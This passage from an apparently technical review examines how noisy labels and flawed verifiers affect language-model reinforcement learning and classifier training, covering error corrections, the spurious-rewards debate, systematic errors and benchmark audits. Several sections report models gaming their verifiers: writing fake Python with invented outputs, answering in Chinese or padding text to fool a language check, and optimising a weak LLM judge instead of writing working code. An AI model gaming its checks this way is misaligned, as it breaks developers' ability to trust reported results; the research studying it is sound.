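If the verifier's error rates are known, an algorithm can try to compensate for them. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, developed two such corrections. The backward correction adjusts each reward so that its average equals the reward from a perfect verifier. A standard way to do this is to replace a reward R with

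(R − ψ)/(φ − ψ),

which averages 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones. The price is more variable rewards when J is small. In GRPO, the place where the correction enters also matters. Subtracting the group's average and dividing by its standard deviation cancels any fixed shift or positive scaling, so applying this formula beforehand would change nothing.

The forward correction weights accepted and rejected answers differently, so that the average update points in the same direction as with clean rewards. It needs only the rate at which the verifier rejects correct answers. Cai and colleagues estimate that rate during training by having a small language model recheck rejected answers. This could recover, for example, a correct answer of 12/36 that a rule rejected because the reference answer was 1/3. In maths experiments, both corrections improved on uncorrected training, but models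 learned faster with the forward correction and their training remained stable under heavier noise. The estimate depends on the accuracy of the second model, which may share some of the first verifier's mistakes.

Yang and colleagues instead correct the reference answers, replacing one with the model's most common answer only if that answer has become more frequent during training and has usually been the most common. When half the reference answers were replaced with strings that the model never writes, this method raised average accuracy on the six maths tests from 36.1% to 44.9%, about the same as training with 10% corruption. The two conditions make the method more selective than rewarding the majority answer on every question, but a mistake that steadily becomes more common would still meet both.

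Improved training algorithms don't reliably remove the need for good data. The investment firm Bridgewater (2026) reports a test of five of them at a noise rate of 50%, including one designed specifically for noise. Each lost more than 5% accuracy on at least one benchmark compared with training on clean data. On two sets of competition maths problems, the algorithms did no better than training that rewarded only the correct format.

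## The dispute over learning from entirely wrong rewards

In 2025 some studies reported that language models became much better at mathematics when trained with random rewards, or with reference answers that were supposedly all wrong. If that were true, there would be no level of label corruption at which learning collapses. Later work found that some of the "wrong" answers were correct, and identified several reasons why test scores can rise even when the rewards contribute nothing.

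### Gains from random and incorrect rewards

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO, varying only the reward. Before training, the model solved 49.4% of the MATH-500 problems. The table shows the change after 300 training steps.

| Reward | Which answers earn it | Change on MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Those that match the reference answer | +29.1 points |
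| Majority vote | Those that match the most common of 64 answers the model gave before training | +27.1 |
| Incorrect | The same, but only on questions where the most common answer is wrong | +24.1 |
| Random | Half of all answers, by coin toss | +21.4 |
| Format | Any that put a final answer in a box | +13.8 |

In theory, random rewards should leave accuracy unchanged because their Youden's index is zero, and incorrect rewards should lower it because theirs is negative. But rewarding answers by a fair coin toss raised accuracy, and rewarding 70%, 30% or 0.1% of them at random also raised it by 15 to 20 points, at different speeds.

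The effect depended heavily on the model. Qwen2.5-7B, a general-purpose model, also improved with incorrect rewards, but OLMo2-7B, from the Allen Institute for AI, improved only with correct ones. Random or incorrect rewards almost never improved Llama and OLMo models and sometimes made them worse.

The results also depended on the test. On AIME 2025, a competition with 30 problems all written after the models' training data ended, correct rewards had a clear advantage. The other rewards changed Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy by between −0.4 and +4.5 points, equivalent to less than two problems.

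### Habits the model already had

Shao and colleagues proposed that training brings out useful behaviors learned in pretraining. Their main example is code reasoning. Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its MATH-500 answers, although it couldn't run the code and had to predict the output. Answers with code were correct 61% of the time, compared with 28% for answers without it. Training with random, incorrect or format rewards raised the share of answers with code to around 90% or more. Averaged over the rewards, 58% of the improvement came from problems where the model switched from plain language to code.

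Code might be more common on easy problems, so Shao and colleagues also tested its effect directly. Making Qwen2.5-Math-7B begin every answer with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its accuracy to 64.4% without any training. The same sentence lowered Llama3.1-8B-Instruct's accuracy from 36.8% to 15.2%. When the researchers gave format rewards only to answers without Python, Qwen2.5-Math-7B stopped improving.

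However, incorrect rewards worked just as well on MATH-500 with this restriction, though less well on harder tests. Code reasoning is therefore only part of the explanation, and Shao and colleagues present it as a case study. Incorrect rewards may also strengthen a habit of avoiding repetition. According to *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025), Qwen2.5-Math-7B repeated itself in up to about 20% of its MATH-500 answers, compared with about 2% for a small Llama model. Almost any training that discourages repetition could therefore raise Qwen's score. This explanation also fits Rahman and colleagues' evidence that pretraining affects how a model responds to noisy rewards.

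### Correct answers among the "wrong" ones

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, checked the reference answers that Shao and colleagues had used as incorrect. In a random sample of 20, eight were actually correct. Some problems had several valid answers, but the original dataset listed only one. In other cases, the checking software didn't match equivalent answers written in different forms.

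To remove such cases, Zhu and Kang asked the language model GPT-5 Pro for every valid answer to each problem. They compared these with the "incorrect" answers, first using software and then using GPT-5 as a judge. They inspected samples of 100 by hand and revised the judge's instructions whenever they found a mistake. The last sample contained no mistakes, which puts the judge's error rate below about 3% with 95% confidence. The procedure removed 16.4% of the data and left 12,769 problems with wrong answers. (If the true share of correct answers were 16.4%, a sample of 20 would contain eight or more only about 1% of the time. Either the first sample was unusual or the procedure missed some.)

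They then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the remaining problems. Its accuracy was 9.0 points lower than with correct answers on MATH-500, 10.0 points lower on AIME and 8.5 points lower on AMC, another competition. Shao and colleagues had found a gap of only five points on MATH-500. The cleaned-up set probably explains some of the difference, but Zhu and Kang's main comparison has no run on the original set to test this. They also used a learning rate ten times higher than the one in *Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025), which followed Shao and colleagues' settings.

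Training on entirely wrong answers still improved the model's single-attempt accuracy somewhat, to about the same level as training with format rewards or slightly below it. With several attempts per problem, however, its success rate was up to 6.1 points lower than the untrained model's, because training had narrowed the range of problems it could solve.

Zhu and Kang attribute the damage to the model's existing mistakes. The wrong reference answers came from the model itself, so it matched them easily. Its average training reward was about 2.5 times as high as with correct answers.

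Training with random whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 as reference answers did more harm than training on the model's own mistakes, leaving accuracy 6.7 to 27.8 points below that of the untrained model. This is surprising because a reference answer that the model never writes should have no effect. Accidental matches may explain the drop. If one answer in a group of 16 matches by chance, GRPO gives it an advantage of +3.87, which strongly reinforces an answer that is probably wrong.

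When Zhu and Kang increased the share of wrong reference answers, accuracy fell steadily, by 1.5 points at 10% and 9.8 points at 100%. They conclude that no noise level is safe. The loss at 10% is small enough to count as tolerance under many definitions, but accuracy neither plateaus nor collapses as noise increases. The decline is also shallow, because format rewards alone produce much of the gain in this setup and wrong answers can do little to reduce that part.

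This is also the study that found that five improved algorithms didn't rescue training at 50% noise. None beat plain GRPO by more than two points on every test, and they remained 3.1 to 7.3 points behind GRPO trained on clean data. One of the five was Cai and colleagues' forward correction, which was given the exact noise rate. It assumes that errors are independent of the question, but in this study they depended on it.

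Bridgewater's AIA Labs partly sponsored the research, and Kang lists the lab as an affiliation. AIA Labs' *Noisy Data Breaks RLVR* (2026) summarises the same study, so it isn't independent confirmation.

### Errors in a real dataset

Zhu and Kang also tested errors that people had made while writing database queries. They used BIRD, a dataset of questions in plain English, each with a query that should retrieve the answer. They found errors in 372 of 600 training examples (62%). One researcher corrected each example and another checked the correction.

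Researchers trained five models with 32 to 685 billion parameters on the original data and on the corrected data, then tested them on questions that others had already corrected. Accuracy was 5.7 to 12.1 points lower with the original data. Forward correction didn't reliably help, and left models 5.1 to 16.3 points behind those trained on corrected data.

This comparison is stronger evidence about practice than the mathematics experiments, because nobody introduced the errors deliberately. The result also can't be due to Qwen's behavior alone, since the comparison included Llama, DeepSeek and OpenAI models. But it tested only two noise levels, so it can't show whether a smaller share of errors would have been harmless. Training on 600 examples also gives a model little chance to average out mistakes.

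### Clipping in the training algorithm

The audit doesn't affect the results for random rewards, because those rewards use no reference answers. Shao and colleagues point out that, under GRPO, random rewards make correct answers less likely as often as they make them more likely. They attribute the gains to clipping, which limits the size of each update.

GRPO compares each token's current probability with its probability when the model wrote the answer. Once the probability has risen by more than 20%, clipping cancels further upward pushes but still allows downward ones. Once it has fallen by more than 20%, clipping cancels further downward pushes. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the result with two tokens. A token with a probability of 0.5 has limits at 0.4 and 0.6, so clipping keeps it in that range under random pushes. A token with a probability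 of 0.85 has an upper limit of 1.02, which it can never reach because a probability can't exceed 1. Clipping can therefore limit how far likely tokens fall without limiting how far they rise, so the model does more of what it already tended to do.

Shao and colleagues tested this by disabling clipping in three ways. Random rewards raised accuracy by about 21 points with clipping. Without it, they produced no reliable gain, although accuracy in individual runs could rise or fall considerably by chance. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues found that under random rewards, accuracy stayed flat with two other algorithms, RLOO and REBEL, but could rise or fall with GRPO and PPO. In a simple choice problem without a language model, GRPO also favoured options that were already likely.

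Chen and colleagues got nearly the opposite result. In their repeated runs with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, accuracy often rose without clipping and sometimes fell with it. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and they calculate that its contribution to training was at least 17 times smaller than that of the unclipped rewards. The conflicting runs are a bigger problem for the clipping explanation than this calculation is. A small but consistent bias can still matter when much larger random updates cancel out, so the calculation alone doesn't rule clipping out.

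They also tested whether the gains come from a change in exploration, meaning how varied the model's answers are. The answers became less varied with clipping and more varied without it, but accuracy could improve in both cases. On a harder set of training problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy fluctuated without clearly improving. So neither an increase nor a decrease in exploration is enough to explain the gains.

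Chen and colleagues suggest instead that random rewards do less damage to stronger models. Suppose *n* of 16 answers are correct and rewards are measured relative to the group average. Replacing a perfect verifier with coin tosses then reduces the total reward of the correct answers by *n*(16 − *n*)/16 on average, which is 4 when half the answers are correct and 1.75 when 14 are. But a perfect verifier would have given the correct answers exactly this total, so with coin tosses their total is zero on average, whatever the value of *n*. The analysis helps to explain why accuracy fluctuates less in stronger models, but not why it would rise.

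In their revised abstract from February 2026, two months after Chen and colleagues' paper, Shao and colleagues still give clipping as the explanation. They also write that gains from random rewards "do not reflect genuine capability improvements".

### Test problems in the pretraining data

Wu and colleagues argue that Qwen had already seen the test. They gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and asked them to continue:

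| | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500: rest of the problem reproduced exactly | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| MATH-500: correct answer given anyway | 53.6% | 2.4% |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025): rest reproduced exactly | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025): correct answer given anyway | 2.0% | 1.0% |

A model that can complete half the problems word for word was very likely trained on them. To test whether this explains the gains, Wu and colleagues generated new arithmetic problems with five or ten steps and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on them. Correct rewards steadily improved performance. Random rewards gave unstable results with no reliable gain, and rewarding only wrong answers quickly destroyed performance.

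Theory predicts these results, but the new problems differ from MATH-500 in more than being new. They are all long calculations, and the correct reward gave partial credit for close answers while the random one was all or nothing. The experiment shows that random rewards don't reliably teach arithmetic, but it can't fully determine whether the gains on MATH-500 came from memorised problems or from habits that happen to help with that benchmark.

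The two explanations also overlap. When Qwen solved a truncated problem, its answer sometimes contained Python code, so code reasoning may be part of what it memorized. But Shao and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-Math-7B stays accurate when the numbers in familiar problems change, which recalling old answers can't explain.

Chen and colleagues object that random rewards also helped a Llama model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek's R1. Without clipping, its MATH-500 accuracy rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, before training broke down. But they also note signs of contamination in the original Llama model and in R1, so memorisation could still explain the gain. Their better evidence is that the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which may have seen the same problems, didn't improve in the same way, so contamination alone is not enough to produce the gain.

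### Controls for a flat tolerance curve

When accuracy barely changes as labels get worse, the learner may really be tolerating errors. But some of the "wrong" labels may be right, or the test may measure something that the labels never taught. The following checks help to tell these apart:

| Check | Real tolerance | Partly correct "noise" | Score that doesn't depend on the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
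| Test the untrained model with a good prompt | Well below the trained model | Well below the trained model | Often close to the trained model |
| Train with random rewards | Little or no gain | Little or no gain | Large gain |
| Repeat with a second model family | Some tolerance again | Some tolerance again | Gain from bad labels often disappears |
| Check a sample of the "wrong" labels | Nearly all wrong | Many correct | Nearly all wrong |

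Qwen's score before training is easy to underestimate. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up by the original researchers, describes a meaningless prompt that raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 19.4 points over the default prompt, almost as much as random rewards did. In the one-example study, showing the model one worked example raised its score from 51.0% to 75.4%, although training on that example raised it further. Wu and colleagues found that much of the apparent gain from training disappears if the untrained model answers without the official chat template, the standard text that surrounds each question.

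Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that reinforcement learning should at least beat such free improvements before anyone credits it with better reasoning. The scores before and after training must also come from the same evaluation setup, since a better setup could raise both.

A run with random rewards shows how much of the gain depends on the labels. In Shao and colleagues' experiment, correct rewards added 29.1 points and random ones added 21.4, so at most 7.7 points depended on correct labels. A noisy run that added 26.2 points would keep 90% of the total gain but only about 62% of the part that depends on the labels, so the first figure would overstate its tolerance. The conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends both this control and tests on several model families. Testing a second family is informative mainly when its pretraining differs, and a different result doesn't prove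 that the experiment was flawed, because real tolerance also varies between models.

A small audit can reveal whether some of the supposedly wrong labels are correct. If 16.4% of them are, a random sample of 20 will include at least one correct label 97% of the time. Measuring the share accurately takes a larger sample, but even a rough estimate helps correct the reported noise levels. At 16.4%, a set described as 100% wrong is about 84% wrong, and a drop in performance that starts when half the labels are wrong would appear to start at 60%.

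Finally, each setting needs several training runs. With random rewards, accuracy can drift far up or down, so a single run in which it stays level or improves is weak evidence of tolerance.

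## Systematic errors compared with random ones

Labelling rules, image searches and verifiers usually repeat the same mistakes, while experiments so far have mostly added random ones. Tests with random labels can therefore overestimate how many systematic errors a learner can tolerate, although one large experiment found the opposite. The effect of systematic errors depends largely on which inputs have the wrong labels and how easily the learner can copy or avoid the errors.

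### Why repeated errors don't cancel

Suppose 10% of the labels in a two-class dataset are wrong. If the errors are random, 90% of the labels are correct on every kind of input. If they are systematic, they might all fall in a recognisable group that makes up one eighth of the inputs, and 80% of the labels in that group would be wrong.

A learner that copies a single label per input is right 90% of the time in both cases. A learner that takes a majority vote among 11 similar examples is right more than 99.9% of the time with the random errors, because the vote removes scattered errors. With the systematic errors it is right only 88% of the time, because the vote reinforces errors that the examples share.

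A wrong label can win such a vote only where more than half the labels are wrong. If each input has one certain correct class, a wrong-label rate of w can therefore mislead a learner with unlimited data on at most a fraction 2w of inputs. At w = 10%, the worst arrangement of errors makes the learner wrong on almost 20% of inputs, while uniform noise at the same rate causes no mistakes. The relative signal strength reflects this difference, but calculating that strength requires knowing the correct label frequencies.

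### Where the errors fall

*Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution* (Oyen, Kucer and colleagues, 2022) begins with errors that depend only on the class. If each class has s equally likely wrong labels, the correct label remains the most common until the wrong-label rate reaches s/(s + 1). This threshold is 67% with two possible wrong labels and 83% with five.

They then made the errors depend on the input as well. They generated points from up to ten clusters, some overlapping, and trained a small neural network on 100 points per class. In the most harmful design, errors were most likely on the points whose correct class was clearest, and each mislabelled point received the label of its next most likely class. Accuracy dropped significantly when only 10% or 20% of the labels were wrong.

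The mislabelled points lie far from the true boundary between the classes, although the paper's abstract describes this as noise that "targets decision boundaries". They cause damage by creating a false boundary in a region that the network would otherwise classify correctly. Errors close to the true boundary mostly affect points that are ambiguous anyway.

In another design, every example was equally likely to be mislabeled, and only the choice of wrong label depended on the input. The results were statistically indistinguishable from those with class-dependent errors, so which examples were mislabeled mattered more than which wrong label they received.

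The effect was smaller on photographs. Oyen and colleagues used a fixed measure of visual similarity to decide which CIFAR images to mislabel, and compared the results with those from class-dependent errors at the same rate. The table shows the results for ordinary training with five possible wrong labels per class.

| Dataset | Wrong labels | Errors depend on the class | Errors depend on the image |
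|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 20% | 80.8% | 78.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 40% | 66.9% | 63.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 20% | 57.5% | 54.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 40% | 47.8% | 39.3% |

In an appendix on artificial data with up to 50 classes, Oyen and colleagues note that the difference between systematic and random errors seemed to shrink as the number of classes grew. In the CIFAR results, however, the difference is larger with 100 classes than with 10.

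### Wrong images from a web search

Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Synthetic Noise*, found that real errors can do less harm than random ones. They collected images from Google for two datasets, Mini-ImageNet (100 classes from ImageNet) and Stanford Cars (196 car models), mostly by searching for the class names. For each of 212,588 images, three to five people judged whether the image matched its label.

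The researchers then replaced between 5% and 80% of the original training images with web images that didn't match the labels, which they left unchanged. For comparison, they changed the same share of labels to wrong classes chosen uniformly at random. The table shows a standard network's best accuracy during training and its final accuracy when 60% of the labels were wrong.

| Dataset and starting point | Uniform errors, best | Uniform errors, end | Web errors, best | Web errors, end |
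|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mini-ImageNet, untrained network | 44.6% | 26.0% | 57.6% | 49.0% |
| Mini-ImageNet, pretrained network | 80.5% | 40.9% | 78.6% | 70.3% |
| Stanford Cars, untrained network | 9.1% | 6.8% | 66.2% | 66.2% |
| Stanford Cars, pretrained network | 47.5% | 32.8% | 73.2% | 71.4% |

Web errors did much less damage than random ones in every comparison except the pretrained network's best accuracy on Mini-ImageNet. That network had already learned the same classes from ImageNet's own labels, so it relied little on the noisy ones.

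Jiang and colleagues suggest that web errors are less harmful because the wrong images resemble the right ones. Many wrong images for "ladybug", for instance, show flies and other insects that belong to none of the 100 classes. These images replace correct examples, but they don't add evidence against the correct answer, as uniform flipping does by putting wrong labels on photographs of ladybugs. Rolnick and colleagues likewise found that randomly labelled photographs did less damage when they came from another dataset.

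The clean test set also doesn't measure all of the harm. A network that has learned to label flies as ladybirds loses no accuracy on a test set without flies, but it would mislabel flies in use.

### Headlines labelled by keyword rules

Errors from labelling rules did far more damage than random errors in a study of text. In *Is BERT Robust to Label Noise?*, Zhu, Hedderich and colleagues (2022) trained BERT, a pretrained language model, to sort news by topic. They added random errors to the labels in AG-News, an English dataset with four topics. They also used headlines in Hausa and Yorùbá that had been labelled by keyword rules. One rule recognised the topic "Africa" from a list of African countries and capitals. People had labelled the same headlines, so the researchers could measure the rules' error rates.

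| Dataset | Training examples | Source of errors | Wrong labels | Accuracy with correct labels | Accuracy with noisy labels, stopping early | Accuracy with noisy labels, full training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG-News | 108,000 | Uniform noise | 70% | 94.4% | 85.5% | 43.8% |
| Yorùbá | 1,340 | Keyword rules | 33% | 74.5% | 64.7% | 63.9% |
| Hausa | 2,045 | Keyword rules | 50% | 83.6% | 47.0% | 47.0% |

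With early stopping, BERT lost 9 points of accuracy when 70% of the AG-News labels were wrong at random, but 37 points when labelling rules had mislabelled half the Hausa headlines. Errors that depended only on the class were also fairly harmless. Accuracy was still 92.3% when 40% of the labels on each AG-News topic were changed to one particular other topic.

The datasets differ in language, difficulty and size, and Zhu, Hedderich and colleagues didn't add random errors to the Hausa headlines for comparison. But size may matter less than it seems. By the data rule, AG-News with 70% uniform noise retains about as much evidence as 480 clean labels, and the Hausa dataset with 50% uniform noise would retain about as much as 280 clean labels. The distribution of the errors is a more likely explanation. The rules often labelled political headlines "nigeria", and most headlines with that label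 belonged to another topic.

### Early stopping and correction help less

Early stopping almost doubled BERT's accuracy on AG-News with 70% uniform noise, but made no difference on the Hausa headlines. The web-image experiment also showed a much smaller gap between the best accuracy during training and the final accuracy with web errors than with uniform errors. For the network trained from scratch on Stanford Cars with web errors, the two accuracies were identical. Jiang and colleagues conclude that networks may not learn the correct pattern first when the errors come from the web.

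BERT's losses during training help explain why. On AG-News, wrong labels generally had a larger loss than correct ones when training stopped, so the loss separated the two groups well. On the rule-labelled headlines, the groups overlapped much more. A keyword rule's mistakes follow a pattern that a language model can learn, so BERT fitted correct and wrong labels at similar speeds.

Methods that look for suspicious labels therefore have more trouble finding systematic errors. None of the four methods that Zhu, Hedderich and colleagues tested improved accuracy by more than 1.5 percentage points on the rule-labelled data. Supplying the exact error rates for each class didn't help on Hausa, and Co-Teaching, which trains on small-loss examples, reduced accuracy there from 47.0% to 31.7%.

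Web errors can be less harmful than uniform errors under ordinary training but more harmful under a good correction method. Jiang and colleagues developed MentorMix, which favours small-loss examples and trains on blends of images. On Mini-ImageNet with 80% wrong labels, it raised the best accuracy of a network trained from scratch from 25.9% to 59.9% with uniform errors, but only from 48.8% to 50.2% with web errors.

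### Verifiers that repeat a mistake

In reinforcement learning, a model writes its own answers, so it can learn to produce or avoid answers that the verifier misjudges. This weakens the link between Youden's index (J) and learning. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of verifier errors, states that J scales the training signal if errors depend only on whether the answer is correct.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, studied verifiers that break this condition. They trained two language models, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, to add and subtract decimal numbers, and built particular errors into the otherwise exact verifier that checked the answers. Each model trained for 500 steps and never saw the same question twice. The table shows accuracy on 500 new questions.

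| Verifier's error | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts 50% of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects 50% of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects any answer that contains a common formula marker | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts any number within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer that contains "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
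| Accepts any answer that contains "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Before training, Qwen solved 20.6% of the questions and OLMo 16.2%. After 500 steps, OLMo was still more than 13 points behind when the verifier rejected half its correct answers, although the paper describes the effect of random errors as a delay.

Consistently rejecting correct answers did little harm when the model could avoid whatever caused the rejection. Both models learned to stop using the formula marker. In a more extreme test, the verifier rejected every answer in English, so at first it rejected almost all correct answers. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to insert repetitive English words that confused the language detector. Their arithmetic accuracy then recovered, but both had learned unwanted behaviour. If a verifier rejects every answer on some topic, the model can't avoid the error, so it can't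 learn that topic.

Consistently accepting wrong answers was much more harmful. When the verifier accepted approximate answers, the models soon learned to give answers close enough to pass. By about step 50, the verifier accepted almost every wrong answer, so J fell nearly to zero and learning stalled. As with majority-vote rewards, J depended on the model's own answers.

The two trigger words show why some errors limit learning while others destroy it. When "Certainly" earned a reward, the models started their answers with it and then mostly worked through the sum correctly. When "python" earned one, they wrote Python-like code that they couldn't run and made up its output.

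Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with the conditional advantage. They score each answer by its true correctness relative to the model's other answers to the same question, then average the scores of the answers that contain the trigger. A positive average means answers with the trigger tend to be better than the rest. They calculated the conditional advantage for 51 three-word phrases and trained OLMo once with each phrase as the trigger.

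Frequent phrases with a negative conditional advantage led to collapse. Phrases with a positive conditional advantage usually led to a plateau, even if they were rare at first, because they became more common as the model improved. Rare phrases with a negative conditional advantage tended to disappear during training and did no harm.

A verifier with a lower initial error rate can also produce a less accurate model. When the verifier accepted approximate answers only if they were too high, or only if they were too low, it made fewer errors at first than when it accepted both, but the models ended up less accurate, especially OLMo. This is probably because one-sided errors reward models for consistently overestimating or underestimating.

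These are artificial errors in a single arithmetic task, and real verifiers may have several faults at once. But the main patterns held across three repeated runs and in a 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo trained for half as long.

### Language models as verifiers

Plesner and colleagues tested verifiers with naturally occurring errors. They trained Qwen3 8B on the Python problems from their random-flip experiments. Instead of running the unit tests, they had a second language model read the code and predict whether each test would pass.

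| Verifier | Best score | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| Unit tests | 90.0% | 88.4% |
| Language model with 30 billion parameters | 87.1% | 86.9% |
| Language model with 4 billion parameters | 70.4% | 65.2% |

The larger verifier lowered the peak score by about 3 points and the smaller one by nearly 20. With the smaller verifier, the score peaked at step 39 and then declined, while its rewards kept rising. This suggests that the model was learning to satisfy the verifier rather than to write working code, although Plesner and colleagues didn't identify any specific trick.

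Both verifiers recognised more than 90% of the passing results, but the smaller one was wrong more often when it predicted a pass. Randomly flipping 40% of verdicts lowered the best score by about 8 points, and the smaller verifier did more damage than that. If J alone determined the outcome, the smaller verifier's J would have to be below 0.2, so it would accept more than 70% of failing results. Alternatively, the model may have learned to exploit the smaller verifier's errors.

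The experiment can't separate the effect of how often a verifier was wrong from the effect of what it got wrong, because the verifiers differed in both and each had only one training run. Plesner and colleagues also measured each verifier on the answers of the model it was training, so the two sets of error rates come from different answers.

### Errors that the model can produce

A wrong reference answer can mislead a model only if the model sometimes writes it, and the damage depends on how often that happens. Suppose a model answers a question eight times on each visit, and each answer has a 1% chance of matching the wrong reference. At least one of the eight will match on about 8% of visits. If exactly one does, GRPO gives it an advantage of +2.65, while the other seven, including any correct ones, get −0.38. If each answer instead has a 10% chance of matching, at least one matches on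 57% of visits, so GRPO reinforces common mistakes far more than rare ones.

Yang and colleagues derive how much of this noise a model can withstand early in training. They assume that correct answers start out more likely than the wrong reference answers, and that learning from correctly labelled questions also helps with the others. The correct answers then keep gaining ground if the share of questions with a wrong reference answer is below

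γC/(γC + N),

where C and N are the average sizes of the advantages on correctly and wrongly labelled questions, and γ measures how much learning carries over from one question to another. If C and N are equal and γ is 0.5, the limit is one third. If the model never writes the wrong reference answers, N is zero and the limit is 100%, although such labels still waste training questions.

The same principle applies to a verifier's blind spots. Egashira and colleagues also trained a Qwen model that already followed instructions and never wrote "python" in this task. The verifier that had caused the other two models to collapse had no effect on it. An audit of the verifier on a fixed set of answers would give the same result for all three models, so it couldn't predict which of them would collapse.

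The source of a label therefore matters. A corrupted file might contain a reference answer that no model would write, while a language model that generates labels is more likely to make a plausible mistake that the model in training may also make.

### Comparison at similar error rates

The phrase experiments allow a fairly direct comparison. For each phrase, the table gives the share of OLMo's answers that contained it before training, which is roughly the share of wrong answers the verifier accepted at the start.

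| What the verifier wrongly accepts | Share at the start | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random wrong answers | 20% | – | 90% |
| Answers containing "let me verify" | 6% | −0.14 | 89% |
| Answers containing "to the result" | 12% | +0.27 | 68% |
| Answers containing "reason step by" | 13% | −0.13 | 2% |

The last two verifiers started with almost the same error rate, with J close to 0.9, but one led to a plateau and the other to collapse. Random errors at a higher rate reduced performance by only about 4 points. The figures aren't perfectly comparable, because the phrase runs lasted at most 300 steps and were measured on training questions, but differences in method can't plausibly explain a gap this large.

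Across classification and reinforcement learning, the structure of the errors affects the outcome as follows:

| Effect | Classification | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Delays learning or increases the data needed | Uniform errors below the threshold; wrong images from outside the class list | Random errors with J above zero; rejection of something the model can avoid |
| Lowers the ceiling | Errors that outnumber correct labels on some kinds of input | Acceptance of near misses or harmless habits; rejection of a whole topic |
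| Causes collapse | One shared wrong label per class, once more than half the labels are wrong | Acceptance of a common habit that replaces solving the task |

A random-noise test covers only part of the top row. For example, half of the Hausa headlines had wrong labels. At that rate, uniform noise across five classes would leave the correct label well ahead, but the keyword rules left it in the minority under one of the labels.

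How consistently the verifier rewards an error also matters. When the verifier accepted answers containing "python" only 80% of the time, learning was much slower but no longer collapsed completely. At 50%, the models stopped exploiting the word and learned almost as well as with an exact verifier. A trick that always works gets as much reward as a correct answer, but once the model can solve most questions, a trick that works half the time gets less reward on average than trying to answer correctly.

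Occasional accurate checks have a similar effect. Using the exact verifier once every ten steps largely removed the plateaus, although the models usually kept the rewarded habit and combined it with correct reasoning. When the trigger was "python", checking every ten steps only slowed the collapse, and an exact check was needed every second step to prevent it.

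## Checking reliability without human-checked labels

Occasional exact checks can stop a learner from exploiting its verifier, but many developers have no exact checker. They have only automatic labels of unknown quality and a model that agrees with most of them. A measured tolerance for random errors is reassuring only if the labels' real error rate is well below it. Developers can't determine that rate or the model's true accuracy from automatic labels alone.

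### How many labels are wrong in practice

The most thorough audit is Larson and Leach's *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026). RVL-CDIP contains 400,000 scanned pages in 16 categories, with labels taken from the tags in an archive of tobacco-company documents. Seven student volunteers checked every page over about two years, and the project lead reviewed every page they rejected or doubted. The reviewers judged 10.5% of the labels faulty. About 5.2% of the pages fit none of the categories, 3.8% belong in a different one and 1.5% fit more than one. The error rate is 1.5% for résumés but 31.3% for letters, and 84% of the letters that received a new label are memos.

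Verifiers have similar faults. SWE-bench Verified uses unit tests to judge a model's fixes for 500 real software bugs. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), engineers found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of the 138 problems they audited. OpenAI chose problems that a model often failed to solve, and *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) reports that selecting for failure concentrates faulty items in image benchmarks, so the 59.4% rate doesn't apply to the whole set. Even if the other 362 problems had no flaws, 16% of the set would be faulty.

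OpenAI recommended another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 tasks are broken. An automated review counted 200 broken tasks, and human engineers counted 249. Both reviews covered only the 286 tasks that a first filter had flagged, so they would have missed any faults in the rest. Some tests reject correct programs, and others accept incomplete ones. The share of wrong verdicts may differ from the share of broken tasks, because a faulty test can still reject most bad programs.

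Human-written answers can be just as unreliable. Zhou, Colaco and colleagues (*SALUS*, 2026) checked 200 random questions from BIRD, the database-query benchmark, and found that 68 of the reference queries (34%) were wrong. Experts had revised the benchmark in November 2025, but 47 of the 68 errors remained. Other audits of BIRD report error rates from 7% to over 50%, partly because they define errors differently.

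Older image, text and audio benchmarks seem cleaner. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) estimates that at least 3.3% of labels are wrong on average across ten popular test sets. The figure is a lower bound because people checked only the labels that an algorithm had flagged.

Most of these rates are far below the levels of uniform noise at which image classifiers collapse. But the errors aren't uniform, and where the average rate is 10.5%, almost a third of the labels in one category are faulty.

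### Why a fall is hard to see coming

Developers usually hold out some of their labels and measure how often the model agrees with them. Let A be the model's agreement with the original automatic labels. If random draws from K classes have replaced a share r of the held-out labels, the measured agreement is

M = (1 − r)A + r/K.

The first term covers the labels that were not replaced, and the second covers the random ones, which match any given prediction with probability 1/K. As r rises, M depends less on the model. The table is for ten classes.

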